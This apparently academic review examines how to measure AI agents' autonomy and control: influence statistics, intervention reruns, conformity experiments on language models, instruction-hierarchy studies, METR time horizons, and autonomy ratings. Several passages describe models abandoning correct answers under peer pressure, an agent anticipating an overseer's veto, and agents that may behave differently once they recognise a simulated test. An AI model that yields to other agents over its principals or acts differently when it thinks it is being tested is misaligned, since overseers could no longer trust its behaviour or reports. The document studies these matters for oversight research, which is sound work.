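A shared signal can make one agent appear to control another. Suppose a news feed issues a random bit every minute. Program P displays each bit one minute later and program Q displays it two minutes later, and the two programs have no contact. P's current bit always predicts Q's next one, so the transfer entropy from P to Q is 1 bit, and Q's A₀ given P is 0. An analyst who also had the feed's history would find that P adds nothing to the prediction of Q. Copies of one language model share less obvious influences, namely their training and often much of their instructions, so they may act alike without communicating.

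A different problem arises when an agent and its surroundings influence each other. Suppose Copy A writes its plan in a shared file before acting on it. Anyone who reads the file can predict Copy A's next step, so if the file counts as part of Copy A's surroundings, A₀ is 0, the same as if the file had controlled Copy A. A* gives Copy A the maximum score, but it would do the same if another program had written the plan and Copy A had only memorised it. Bertschinger and colleagues recommended one measure for agents with no influence on their surroundings and the other for agents with complete control, but members of a working team are usually somewhere in between.

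They also defined a "causal" version of their measure, which resolves the ambiguity about direction if the analyst knows how the agent and its surroundings interact. As Albantakis (2021) explains in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, causal measures depend on what happens when someone deliberately puts a system into a particular state, for instance by altering a message, so a log of undisturbed behaviour is not enough to calculate them.

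Agents missing from the log can distort the result in either direction. Suppose a hidden program tells Copy B every minute which of two servers to use, and changes its choice one time in ten. Copy B's last server then predicts its next one with 90 percent accuracy, so Copy B scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of autonomy, although it obeys every order. Partial Granger causality, described by Barrett and colleagues, corrects for unmeasured influences only when they affect all the measured variables about equally, whereas the hidden program here influences only Copy B.

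The data required also rises steeply with the number of agents. Even if each agent has only two states, finding A₀ for one agent in a group of ten involves the probabilities of 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of states. For a group of 20, the number is more than two million. Ingel and colleagues studied only one program in one environment, but with 15 states for the program's memory and 6 for the environment, there were 15 × 15 × 6 = 1,350 possible combinations. They estimated the probabilities from 600 time steps, though many of the combinations may never occur.

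Too little data makes the estimates noisy and can also bias them toward low autonomy. If every arrangement of the other agents occurs only once in the log, each appears to predict perfectly what the agent did next. Without a correction, the calculation then gives A₀ = 0, which indicates complete control by the others, for every agent, including any that are completely independent.

Analysts often check an estimate of influence by shuffling one agent's record and seeing whether the apparent influence disappears. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns how this check fails when behaviour changes over time, as it does when agents learn. For example, two agents that improve separately will have records that rise together. Shuffling removes this common trend along with any real influence, so the trend can be mistaken for influence.

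### Groups of language models

Language-model agents mostly affect one another through text, and few messages occur twice, so counting messages can't give reliable estimates of their probabilities. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses a language model to estimate them instead. The model calculates how likely a person's next post is given the discussion so far, then repeats the calculation without one other participant's recent posts. The difference, called semantic transfer entropy, estimates that participant's influence on the person. The method could also be applied to messages between agents.

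A message can make a reply more predictable even if the recipient refuses the request. If a program tells Copy A to use the mirror, the reply "I won't use the mirror" becomes far more likely. Semantic transfer entropy would correctly count this refusal as influence, but refusing an order and obeying it indicate opposite things about an agent's autonomy.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy, meaning information about a group's future that several agents carry only in combination. To limit the amount of data needed, Riedl mostly analysed pairs of agents instead of the whole group, and added half a count to every category so that none was empty. Some groups had no special instructions, some had a persona for each agent, and others were told to think about the other agents. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information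 decomposition* (2026), the groups without special instructions had strong synergy over time but little alignment between agents. Synergy and shared information predicted success only in combination.

Riedl's results are about coordination, and we cannot infer from coordination who is in control. A team of equals and a team with a good manager could both have agents with different roles and a common aim.

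*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) addresses control more directly. It put models of different strength into naming games, in which agents try to settle on the same name for something and no name is correct. Across seven families of models, the stronger model's choice prevailed, and within each family, the stronger a model was, the more influence it had. The agents tended to repeat the most common name in their memory, and this tendency was stronger in larger models.

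No agent in such a game can order another to use a name. In Barber and Martin's terms, the names count as belief influence, so every agent stays fully autonomous even as the group adopts the name the stronger model prefers. Someone who judged control by the outcome would conclude that the stronger model was in control. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second would be more useful to anyone worried about a population of agents drifting towards one model's preferences.

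### Influence without orders

The statistics count anything that helps predict what an agent does, whether an order, a piece of news or a change in the environment. Suppose Copy A uses its main server whenever it is up and a fixed backup when it is down. The state of the main server predicts its choice perfectly, so A₀ is 0, the same as for a program that uses whichever server another program names. By Barber and Martin's definition, only the program that obeys commands has lost any autonomy.

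An analyst could try to separate orders from information by including only orders in E. But someone would have to sort the messages first, and an order may be hard to distinguish from information without knowing how the agent works. The statistics would then add precision to a judgement someone had already made by other means.

The wider measure can also give an agent a lower score for doing its task well. In another of Ingel and colleagues' experiments, a program moved around a five-by-five grid to collect food that appeared in the corners. When the food rarely vanished before the program could reach it, the best policy was to always go after it. Once the program had learned this policy, the food's location determined where it went, and the information unique to its own state fell to 0. A program that moved around the grid following a fixed goal unrelated to the food would have scored higher.

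Bertschinger and colleagues anticipated the problem, observing in a passage that Bown and Martin quote that anyone who knows what is best for a system can predict its behaviour from its surroundings. They therefore require an autonomous system to be "capable of pursuing different objectives in the same environment". The trained program would fail this requirement because its only objective was food, even though no other agent told it which corner to go to.

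## Experiments that change what other agents say or do

An experimenter who can run the agents again doesn't have to rely on a log. Suppose Copy B has just fetched report C, and another program orders it to fetch report D. If Copy B then fetches D, the log doesn't show whether it followed the order or was working through the alphabet by itself. The experimenter can return Copy B to the moment before the order, replace the order with one to fetch report M, and see which report it fetches.

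The general test is to keep the agent's goal, internal state and other information the same, change or remove one input from another agent, and compare the resulting decisions. Many agents choose differently between runs even with identical inputs, so the experimenter has to repeat each version many times and compare how often the agent makes each decision.

Changing what an agent says or does settles some cases that the statistics could not. If a news feed drives both programs P and Q, changing what P displays has no effect on Q. For the exclusive-or agent, whose pick depended on whether its own bit matched another agent's, the experimenter can also change the agent's own bit before the other agent sends its message. The other agent controls the pick if it then changes its message to keep the pick the same, but is only adding noise if its messages stay random.

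### The average change in decisions

Let P(d | m, s) be the probability that an agent in situation s makes decision d after receiving message m. Let m₀ be the message it receives in the comparison, which may be no message at all. The change in that situation is

Δ(s) = ½ Σ |P(d | m, s) − P(d | m₀, s)|,

where the sum runs over all the possible decisions. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 if the message makes no difference, and 1 if the agent never makes the same decision with m as with m₀. Averaging Δ(s) over many situations gives the average change.

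Suppose another program tells Copy A to use server 3. The table gives the probability that Copy A picks each server in two situations.

| Situation | Message | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Δ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All servers look fine | None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| | "Use server 3" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Copy A has found server 3 slow | None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| | "Use server 3" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

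In the first situation, the change is ½(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 0.6, and the average over both is 0.35. A program that shifted by 0.35 in each situation, regardless of its information about the servers, would have the same average. The separate figures are more informative because Copy A usually goes along when it has no objection and mostly refuses when it has one.

Chance produces some change too. If an agent picks between two servers at even odds, the share of runs in which it picks the first server will differ by about 0.06 on average between two sets of 100 runs, even if the message has no effect. The experimenter has to compare any measured change with the change expected from chance.

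Deleting a message also shortens the agent's input, which could itself affect the decision. To avoid this, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), which tests communication between language models, swaps the message for one of about the same length that the same sender wrote for a different example, and compares the receiver's predictions. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) describes a similar rerun that keeps the task and earlier conversation fixed and records how the message changes the probability of each answer.

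### Influence between agents that learn

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a related measure for a different purpose. They rewarded software agents for influencing one another, to see whether this would help them learn to cooperate. If one agent takes action b and another then chooses among actions a in situation s, the influence is

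c = Σ p(a | b, s) log₂ [p(a | b, s) / p(a | s)].

Here p(a | s) is the second agent's average behaviour over all the actions the first might have taken, weighted by how likely each was. The situation s includes what the second agent can see and what it remembers, so correlations that come from the agents' shared past are not counted as influence.

For example, suppose the first agent goes left or right with equal probability, and the second copies it 90 percent of the time. Overall, the second agent also goes left half the time, so c = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits.

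The average of this influence over the first agent's actions equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions in that situation, so it shares a weakness with the statistical measures. If the first agent goes left 99 percent of the time, the average influence falls to about 0.025 bits, even though the second agent is just as likely to copy it. The total variation distance between the second agent's responses to left and right is 0.8 in both cases. The distance is therefore the better measure for an overseer who nearly always gives the same order.

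Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games in which agents gathered apples and did better as a group if they cooperated. Agents with the reward collected more in both. In one game, a rewarded agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A neighbour that saw it move could tell there was an apple outside its own view, and changed its plans.

This counts as high influence, but the neighbour had only gained useful information. In another experiment, agents could send each other symbols, which the receivers could ignore. Agents that were influenced more tended to collect more apples themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. All of this is belief influence, so a high score on this measure does not prove that an agent has lost autonomy.

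*MAGIC* (2026) extends the comparison over several steps. It predicts two futures that differ only in one agent's action, and measures how far the teammates' later states diverge. This can detect slow effects, but it is further from Barber and Martin's definition, because a teammate's state can change even if no one affected its decisions.

### Changing a choice or changing the rule behind it

An input can affect a single choice or the rule by which an agent makes all its choices. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond et al., 2023) introduces "mechanised games", which can represent both kinds of effect. These models include agents' decision rules as well as their actions, so one agent's rule can depend on another's.

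*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 percent of the time, so the mouse goes right. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left once without the mouse knowing, the mouse still goes right. If the mouse learns that the cheese will usually be on the left from then on, it changes its rule and goes left.

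The first experiment intervenes after the mouse has settled on a rule, and the second intervenes early enough for the mouse to adapt. Rerunning Copy B with a different order is the first kind of experiment. It can show how Copy B's current rule responds to orders, but not whether Copy B has that rule because of another agent.

### Language models that see other models' answers

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People gave the actors' answer about 32 percent of the time. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with language models, which are convenient subjects because an experimenter can reset them to exactly the same state.

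Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave 11 models 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, first alone and then after six other agents had answered. They measured the share of each model's correct solo answers that became wrong in the group. For the largest model in each of five families, this share averaged 23.5 percent when the other agents all gave the same wrong answer, and 31.3 percent when those agents had been right in earlier rounds and were wrong only in the last.

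The highest rate, 47.2 percent, came from the reverse arrangement, in which the other agents had been wrong before and were now right. The models lost correct answers by moving away from the group. The total variation distance would include this effect, which a measure that counted only agreement with others would miss. The rates do not account for answers that a longer conversation might have changed anyway.

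*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) used a better baseline. Four small models each saw six simulated answers to every question. When three of the answers were right and the other three were wrong in different ways, the models gave up 15.6 percent of their correct answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, they gave up 62.9 percent. The models differed widely, with Gemma 2 9B going from 10.5 to 18.4 percent and Qwen 2.5 7B from 4.1 to 95.5 percent. When all six simulated peers were unsure, the models still changed 25.3 percent of their answers. An experiment that only compared the answers models gave alone with those they gave after seeing their peers' responses would have counted those changes as the peers' influence.

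A single other agent can change an agent's answer. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) took pairs from a set of seven models that had classified the same text differently, and showed one model the other's answer and explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shift towards the other's answer was above 0.5 for most pairs. The shift depended more on which model saw the answer than on which model gave it. Confidence in the original answer did not prevent a shift. Gemma 3 27B gave the same classification every time for 99.95 percent of sarcastic and literal statements, yet its average shift on that task was 0.89.

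The newest models are also susceptible to other participants' answers. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) came closest to the test described above. They asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill a gap in each of ten sentences. They ran each question 100 times with no other participants, then varied the number of invented participants who all preferred another word, with 100 runs for each number.

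If the other word was one that the model sometimes chose by itself, a single participant raised its share by 22 percentage points and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the word had a very different meaning from the model's favourite, even ten participants had no effect. Other agents could therefore influence the model's choice between words that it already sometimes used, but they could not make it write one that didn't fit. Ten sentences are a small sample, though, and choosing a word is a low-stakes decision.

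### When a message is both information and an order

As in the naming games, the other agents in these experiments couldn't give orders, so the models kept their full autonomy by Barber and Martin's definition. The experiments are good evidence that other agents' text changes decisions, but a rerun measures a message's total effect without separating the effect of the information in it from the effect of any requirement it imposes.

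The same words can be information for an agent or a request for it to act. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email asking when a company's next model will come out. If the user has asked an assistant to summarise new emails, the question is something to report. If the user has asked it to respond to them, the question is a request to act on. Deleting the email would change the assistant's output in both cases.

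The sender's role also matters. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it in 13.3 percent of trials when the peers were unlabelled, 19.6 percent when they were labelled safety-aligned, and 6.2 percent when they were labelled not safety-aligned. Even membership of a meaningless "Group Blue" or "Group Green" affected the rate. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate for unlabelled peers, to 6.7 percent.

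A label such as "team leader" sounds more like authority, though it may also persuade by conveying information, because leaders tend to know more. When Qu and colleagues gave one peer in the evenly divided group such a label, the share of correct answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6 to 20.6 percent. Models also moved towards the labelled peers' answer far more often when five peers were labelled than when one was. The second result is weak evidence about authority, because the unlabelled peers always gave the opposite answer, so going from one label to five also turned a minority of one into a majority of five.

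With actual instructions, models often disregard the sender's official rank. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 models conflicting instructions, such as different ways to write the names in a file, and varied how each one arrived. The operator, the party that deploys a model, gives it standing orders in a part of the input called the system message. When the system message came first and conflicted with a later instruction, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed the system message in 76 percent of the replies that obeyed one of the two. Qwen 3 models did so in only 6 to 17 percent.

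For tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's instruction less often when it appeared in the system message than when it appeared in an ordinary user message with the same label. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The list of available tools is also in the system message, which may explain part of the difference. Position also had a large effect, as models followed the first of two conflicting lines in the same message 72 to 95 percent of the time. Experimenters who want to measure authority therefore need to keep the messages in the same order, or they could mistake an effect of position for an effect of authority.

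Experiments can separate the influence of information from other reasons for going along with a group. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had six models vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. Each prompt gave the model a preference and told it that others preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models switched more often when the vote was public than when it was secret, though the others' opinions were the same and the public vote gave no extra information about which fruit was better. Five switched more often if the others had inspected the room's colours and lighting, which is a good reason to trust their opinions.

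A similar design would work for orders. Suppose Copy A uses a mirror site in 10 percent of runs without a message and in 70 percent when another program orders it to. Copy A may have inferred from the order that the main server is down. The experimenter can repeat both versions after giving Copy A proof that all the servers work. If the order still raises the share from 10 to 40 percent, a suspected outage doesn't explain that 30-point rise. Copy A may still suppose that the sender has another good reason, so the order could add that the sender picked the mirror by tossing a coin. Any remaining rise is hard to explain except as obedience.

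### Two overseers who send the same order

Suppose two overseers both order Copy B to fetch report 12, and Copy B obeys any order it receives. Removing either order alone changes nothing, because Copy B still obeys the other. A test that removes one input at a time therefore gives each overseer an influence of 0, although Copy B decided nothing.

The opposite error occurs if Copy B acts only when both overseers order it to. Removing either order then stops it, so each overseer gets an influence of 1, and together they appear to control two decisions when there was only one. Testing every combination of orders distinguishes the cases. The table gives the probability that Copy B fetches report 12.

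| Orders received | Copy B obeys any order | Copy B needs both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley–Shubik index assigns each overseer one half in both cases. This divides control fairly, but only the full table shows whether one overseer could act without the other.

The experiment by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou shows something close to duplication. Going from five participants to ten changed the average shift by less than 3 points, so removing half of the ten would have wrongly suggested that those five hardly mattered. Adding up the effects of single participants would be just as misleading, because ten effects of 22 points add up to 220, and no share can rise by more than 100 points.

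Contradicting one of the messages is no substitute for removing it. Soffer and colleagues found that models followed a wrong majority from their own group in 16.7 percent of trials, and in 21.4 percent when a member of the other group gave the right answer. When the messages are orders, a contradiction also raises the separate question of which overseer Copy B obeys.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional agent, as it does for the voting indices, so testing all of them soon becomes impractical. At 100 runs per combination, ten agents would require 102,400 runs, and twenty would require more than 100 million.

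A plan that needs fewer runs is to test all the agents together, none of them, each one alone, and the full group with each one left out in turn. For n agents this takes 2n + 2 versions, so ten agents need 22 versions, or 2,200 runs at 100 runs per version. If each agent's order is enough by itself but none is necessary, the orders are duplicates. The plan fails if Copy B obeys whenever any two of the ten agents agree. No single agent's order is then sufficient or necessary, and the experimenter learns only that the group as a whole controls the decision.

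### Proposing only what the overseer will approve

Suppose Copy A has learned that its overseer blocks every file over 100 megabytes, and has stopped proposing them. The overseer then makes no corrections for the experimenter to remove. If the experimenter secretly switches off the veto, Copy A still proposes only small files, so it never discovers the change. The overseer's measured influence is therefore 0, the same as if Copy A had always preferred small files.

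In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the veto has shaped Copy A's decision rule, so the experimenter has to intervene in a way that lets the rule change. The simplest method is to announce that today's proposals need no approval. If large files then rise from 0 to 40 percent of Copy A's proposals, the expected veto accounts for a change of 0.4. Copy A has to believe the announcement, which should not mention file size because Copy A might take that as a suggestion.

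If Copy A keeps a record of past vetoes, the experimenter can instead delete the record and see what Copy A proposes. This doesn't work if the caution comes from training. Kenton and colleagues point out that a trained program with a fixed policy usually won't adapt when the consequences of its actions change, though retraining it under the new conditions would produce a different policy. The experimenter would then have to train a second Copy A without the overseer, which takes far more computation than rerunning the first.

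The fruit vote suggests that language models adjust in advance, without being corrected or given an order. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted when Bito and colleagues made the vote public, but it switched to the others' choice much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. However, an expected review would presumably count as belief influence, like an expected check, so the changed vote does not establish that the model lost any autonomy.

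Switching off a veto is also riskier than deleting a message from a rerun, because nobody can stop a bad proposal while the veto is off. The experiment should therefore run in a simulation, but an agent that recognises the simulation may not behave as it normally would.

In a larger group, the two problems combine. If two overseers both block large files, announcing that one is away doesn't change Copy A's proposals, because Copy A still expects the other to object. The experimenter therefore has to test combinations of absences. The remaining overseers may also become stricter when a colleague leaves, which changes Copy A's proposals for a different reason. In a group of ten agents, each agent's rule could depend on those of the other nine, so there are 90 possible dependencies to check. If Copy A's caution comes from training, the experimenter has to retrain it for every combination of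 overseers, which takes eight training runs for three overseers and 1,024 for ten.

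## Ratings by capability, task scope and permission

A company that only wants to know how closely to watch an agent it has bought can't realistically train that agent a thousand times. Companies and regulators mostly rely on ratings of what an agent can do, how wide a range of tasks it handles, or what it may do without approval. Many of these ratings use the word "autonomy", but few directly measure control over decisions.

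### The length of task a model can complete

The best-known rating of agents' capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined it as how long human experts typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a time horizon of two hours has roughly an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

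METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the time horizon, the probability of success is

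P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 40-hour tasks 50 percent of the time, at 10-hour tasks 80 percent of the time and at 160-hour tasks 20 percent of the time.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and time horizons were doubling about every seven months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours by March 2026. In November 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every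 3.6 months. That rate multiplies the horizon by about 10 in a year, compared with about 3.3 when it doubled every seven months.

The trend is more certain than any single figure. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The same proportional increase in horizon can also be harder at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so the tenfold increase from 3 to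 30 minutes was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

None of these figures measures control. In a METR test, the agent works out how to do the task, and nobody gives it orders along the way. All the models have much the same control over their decisions, so the differences between their horizons reflect capability. METR warns that the horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously. It also counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. An agent that solved them all without interruption would have decided for itself throughout, but its horizon would be no longer than if someone had handed it the problems one by one.

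A long horizon is also a limited guide to how much control an agent ought to have. A computer can check the results of METR's original tasks, but choosing subgoals largely involves judging what is worth doing. The November update included some tasks that require this judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, a considerable improvement over models from a year earlier, which had been clearly below it. For a manager deciding whether an agent should set its own subgoals, a result like this is more relevant than another doubling of the horizon.

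*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, has an older scale that rates AI systems' capability by comparing them with people. A system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. A separate scale rates autonomy by whether the AI serves as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. Greater capability unlocks the higher levels of autonomy, but people can still choose a lower one. The paper therefore distinguishes capability from permission, though it treats capability as a limit on how much permission makes sense.

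### The range of tasks

Task scope is easy to confuse with freedom from supervision because designers often extend both at once. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares scales from several fields, including the levels of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International. A level 4 car deals with its own failures in certain environments, and a level 5 car does so in any environment. The step from level 4 to level 5 increases task scope, but on a street where both cars can drive, each has the same control over its steering and speed.

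Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, separated capability, task scope and permission more clearly. They rated agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment), goal complexity (how far it can break a goal down into subgoals) and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). But their autonomy scale still combines task scope with freedom from oversight, so it partly overlaps with generality.

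Suppose one program files a company's invoices without asking anyone, while another handles all the company's correspondence but needs a manager's approval for each letter. The first has a narrow scope and a lot of freedom, and the second has the reverse. A scale on which scope and freedom rise together cannot easily place either program. Barber and Martin's measure can, because it scores each goal separately and control depends on who makes the decisions, while scope affects how many there are.

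### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* comes closer to rating control. It divides autonomy into five levels based on the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | How the user takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Calls on the agent for particular steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work |
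| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Answers questions, requests changes and can pause the work |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Supplies passwords, clears obstacles and approves consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Reads the logs and can shut the agent down |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate the levels with a single agent whose model, tools and computer never change. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user decides to search for reports and then analyse data, while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. At level 3, the agent drafts the plan and the user tells it to drop a step. At level 4, the agent picks the data and the report's format, and asks only for a password and final confirmation of the format. At level 5, it delivers the finished report. Because the agent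 is equally capable throughout, the levels reflect who makes the decisions, as in the radar simulations, which also used identical agents.

The two ends of this scale match Barber and Martin's fairly well. An operator makes nearly all the decisions and an observer makes none. A collaborator resembles a partner in a consensus group. The match is less clear at level 3, where a consultant may supply information by mentioning a preference or intervene in the decision by having a step removed from the plan.

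The levels also describe how the user is involved, but not how much. At level 4, the user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. One user might list only login screens and another every purchase, but both agents would have the same rating. A level 4 agent with a long list could easily have less control than a level 3 agent that consults its user twice a day.

Another gap comes from defining a user as whoever makes the initial request. This works well for a chain of agents. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist program, the chatbot is the specialist's user, and its orders affect the specialist's level. But a security program that blocks the specialist's searches made no request, so it is not a user. The specialist could be at level 5 even if another program repeatedly overruled it. Barber and Martin's definition would count those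 interventions.

### Certificates and assisted tests

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. An outside body, such as a government agency, nonprofit or company, would issue them. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The outside body would run private tests before issuing the certificate. Each certificate would apply to a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed.

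Other developers could use the certificates to put together teams of agents. A team made up only of level 1 agents would wait for someone to assign it work, while level 5 agents might communicate so rarely that nobody could steer the team or trace its faults. Certificates could also improve risk assessments that only test whether an agent can complete a dangerous task alone, since an agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" may be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

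The renewal rule would be hard to apply in a large multi-agent system, because each agent's environment includes the others. If ten companies each updated their own agent once a month, every agent's environment would change nine times a month. The issuer would have to ignore most of these changes or repeat the tests constantly. A certificate also sets only an upper limit on autonomy, so a level 4 agent might only ever follow instructions.

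Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and reaches level 5 if its success rate meets a chosen threshold. Otherwise, a user starts giving approvals, as at level 4, and becomes more involved each round until the agent meets the threshold. The least involvement needed to meet it determines the agent's level.

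This procedure records user involvement, which ordinary benchmarks do not, but it does not fully separate autonomy from capability. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60 percent of tasks alone, 85 percent with approvals and 95 percent with advice. It is at level 5 if the threshold is 50 percent, level 4 if it is 80 percent and level 3 if it is 90 percent, although neither the agent nor its permissions have changed. An agent can also be rated level 4 either because it makes mistakes that an approver catches or because its developer built it to wait for approval, even though it works perfectly. Logs of user involvement could help distinguish these cases if the user noted why each intervention was necessary. The tester could also remove the approval requirement and see whether the agent still succeeds.

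### Permission below capability

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil give each system two ratings. The company needed a way to decide how much freedom to allow its AI agents.

| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Permission: what the company allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give a result when called, such as recognising a pattern | Carry out a single task when a person calls on it |
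| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Recommend actions that people carry out |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a defined task | Act under supervision, with approvals, reversible steps or other safeguards |
| 4 | Plan open-ended work from a goal | Act without approval of each step, within limits set beforehand |
| 5 | Monitor, adapt and run a whole operation | Decide without human intervention, within set policies |

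Reviewers rate capability first, and that rating sets the highest permission level they may consider. If the risk is unacceptable at that level, they look for a lower one. If the risk is unacceptable even at level 1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems already in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work at level 4, but the company keeps it at level 3 because an unsupervised repair might corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of level 3, but the company allows it only to give advice, because equipment of the wrong size is practically impossible to replace once it is down a well. These cases are good evidence that an organisation can deliberately hold permission below capability, but they don't test whether doing so reduces errors.

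Each specialist agent in the sensor system has a capability of 3, but the whole system reaches 4 because a supervising agent breaks a request such as "find and fix data gaps" into steps and sends them to the specialists. The company rates the whole system, which is sensible if it wants to know what the system might do to its data. But the rating does not measure how the agents divide the decisions. The supervising agent decides which specialist works on what, so it has much more control over the shared goal than the specialists do.

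The permission scale also mixes in task scope, rising from a single local task to the whole organisation as approval becomes less strict. A thermostat shows why this is a problem. It can do very little, so its capability would presumably be 1 and its permission could not exceed that, but it switches the heating on and off all day without anyone prompting it. Zheng and colleagues do allow that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, which describes the thermostat better than their table does.

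### Reading the code

An agent's stated permissions may differ from what its code allows. Cihon and colleagues therefore rated agents by reading their orchestration code, the ordinary software that passes messages between language models, runs their tools and determines when they stop. This doesn't require running the agent, so it is cheaper than a live test and avoids the risk that the agent does damage.

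They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for teams of language-model agents. They scored two attributes of impact (actions and environment) and three of oversight (orchestration, human involvement and observability). Much of the scoring depended on a few settings, such as the one that determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when it is about to stop, or never. Three researchers scored every application and agreed on the results.

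| Attribute | What earns the highest autonomy score | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent can run any code | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Environment | It has access to the internet and the computer it runs on | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Orchestration | Agents can interact without a fixed limit | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Human involvement | It never consults a user | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Observability | It keeps no logs | 5 | 5 | 0 |

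Seven of the ten applications never consulted a user, and eight could run any code. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests that the people who write a framework strongly influence how much oversight its users end up with. Composio was an exception, consistently overriding a default that would have run its code in a sealed-off part of the computer.

The researchers' independent scores matched moderately well. Agreement was 0.64 overall, 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human involvement, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add tools that don't appear in the standard settings.

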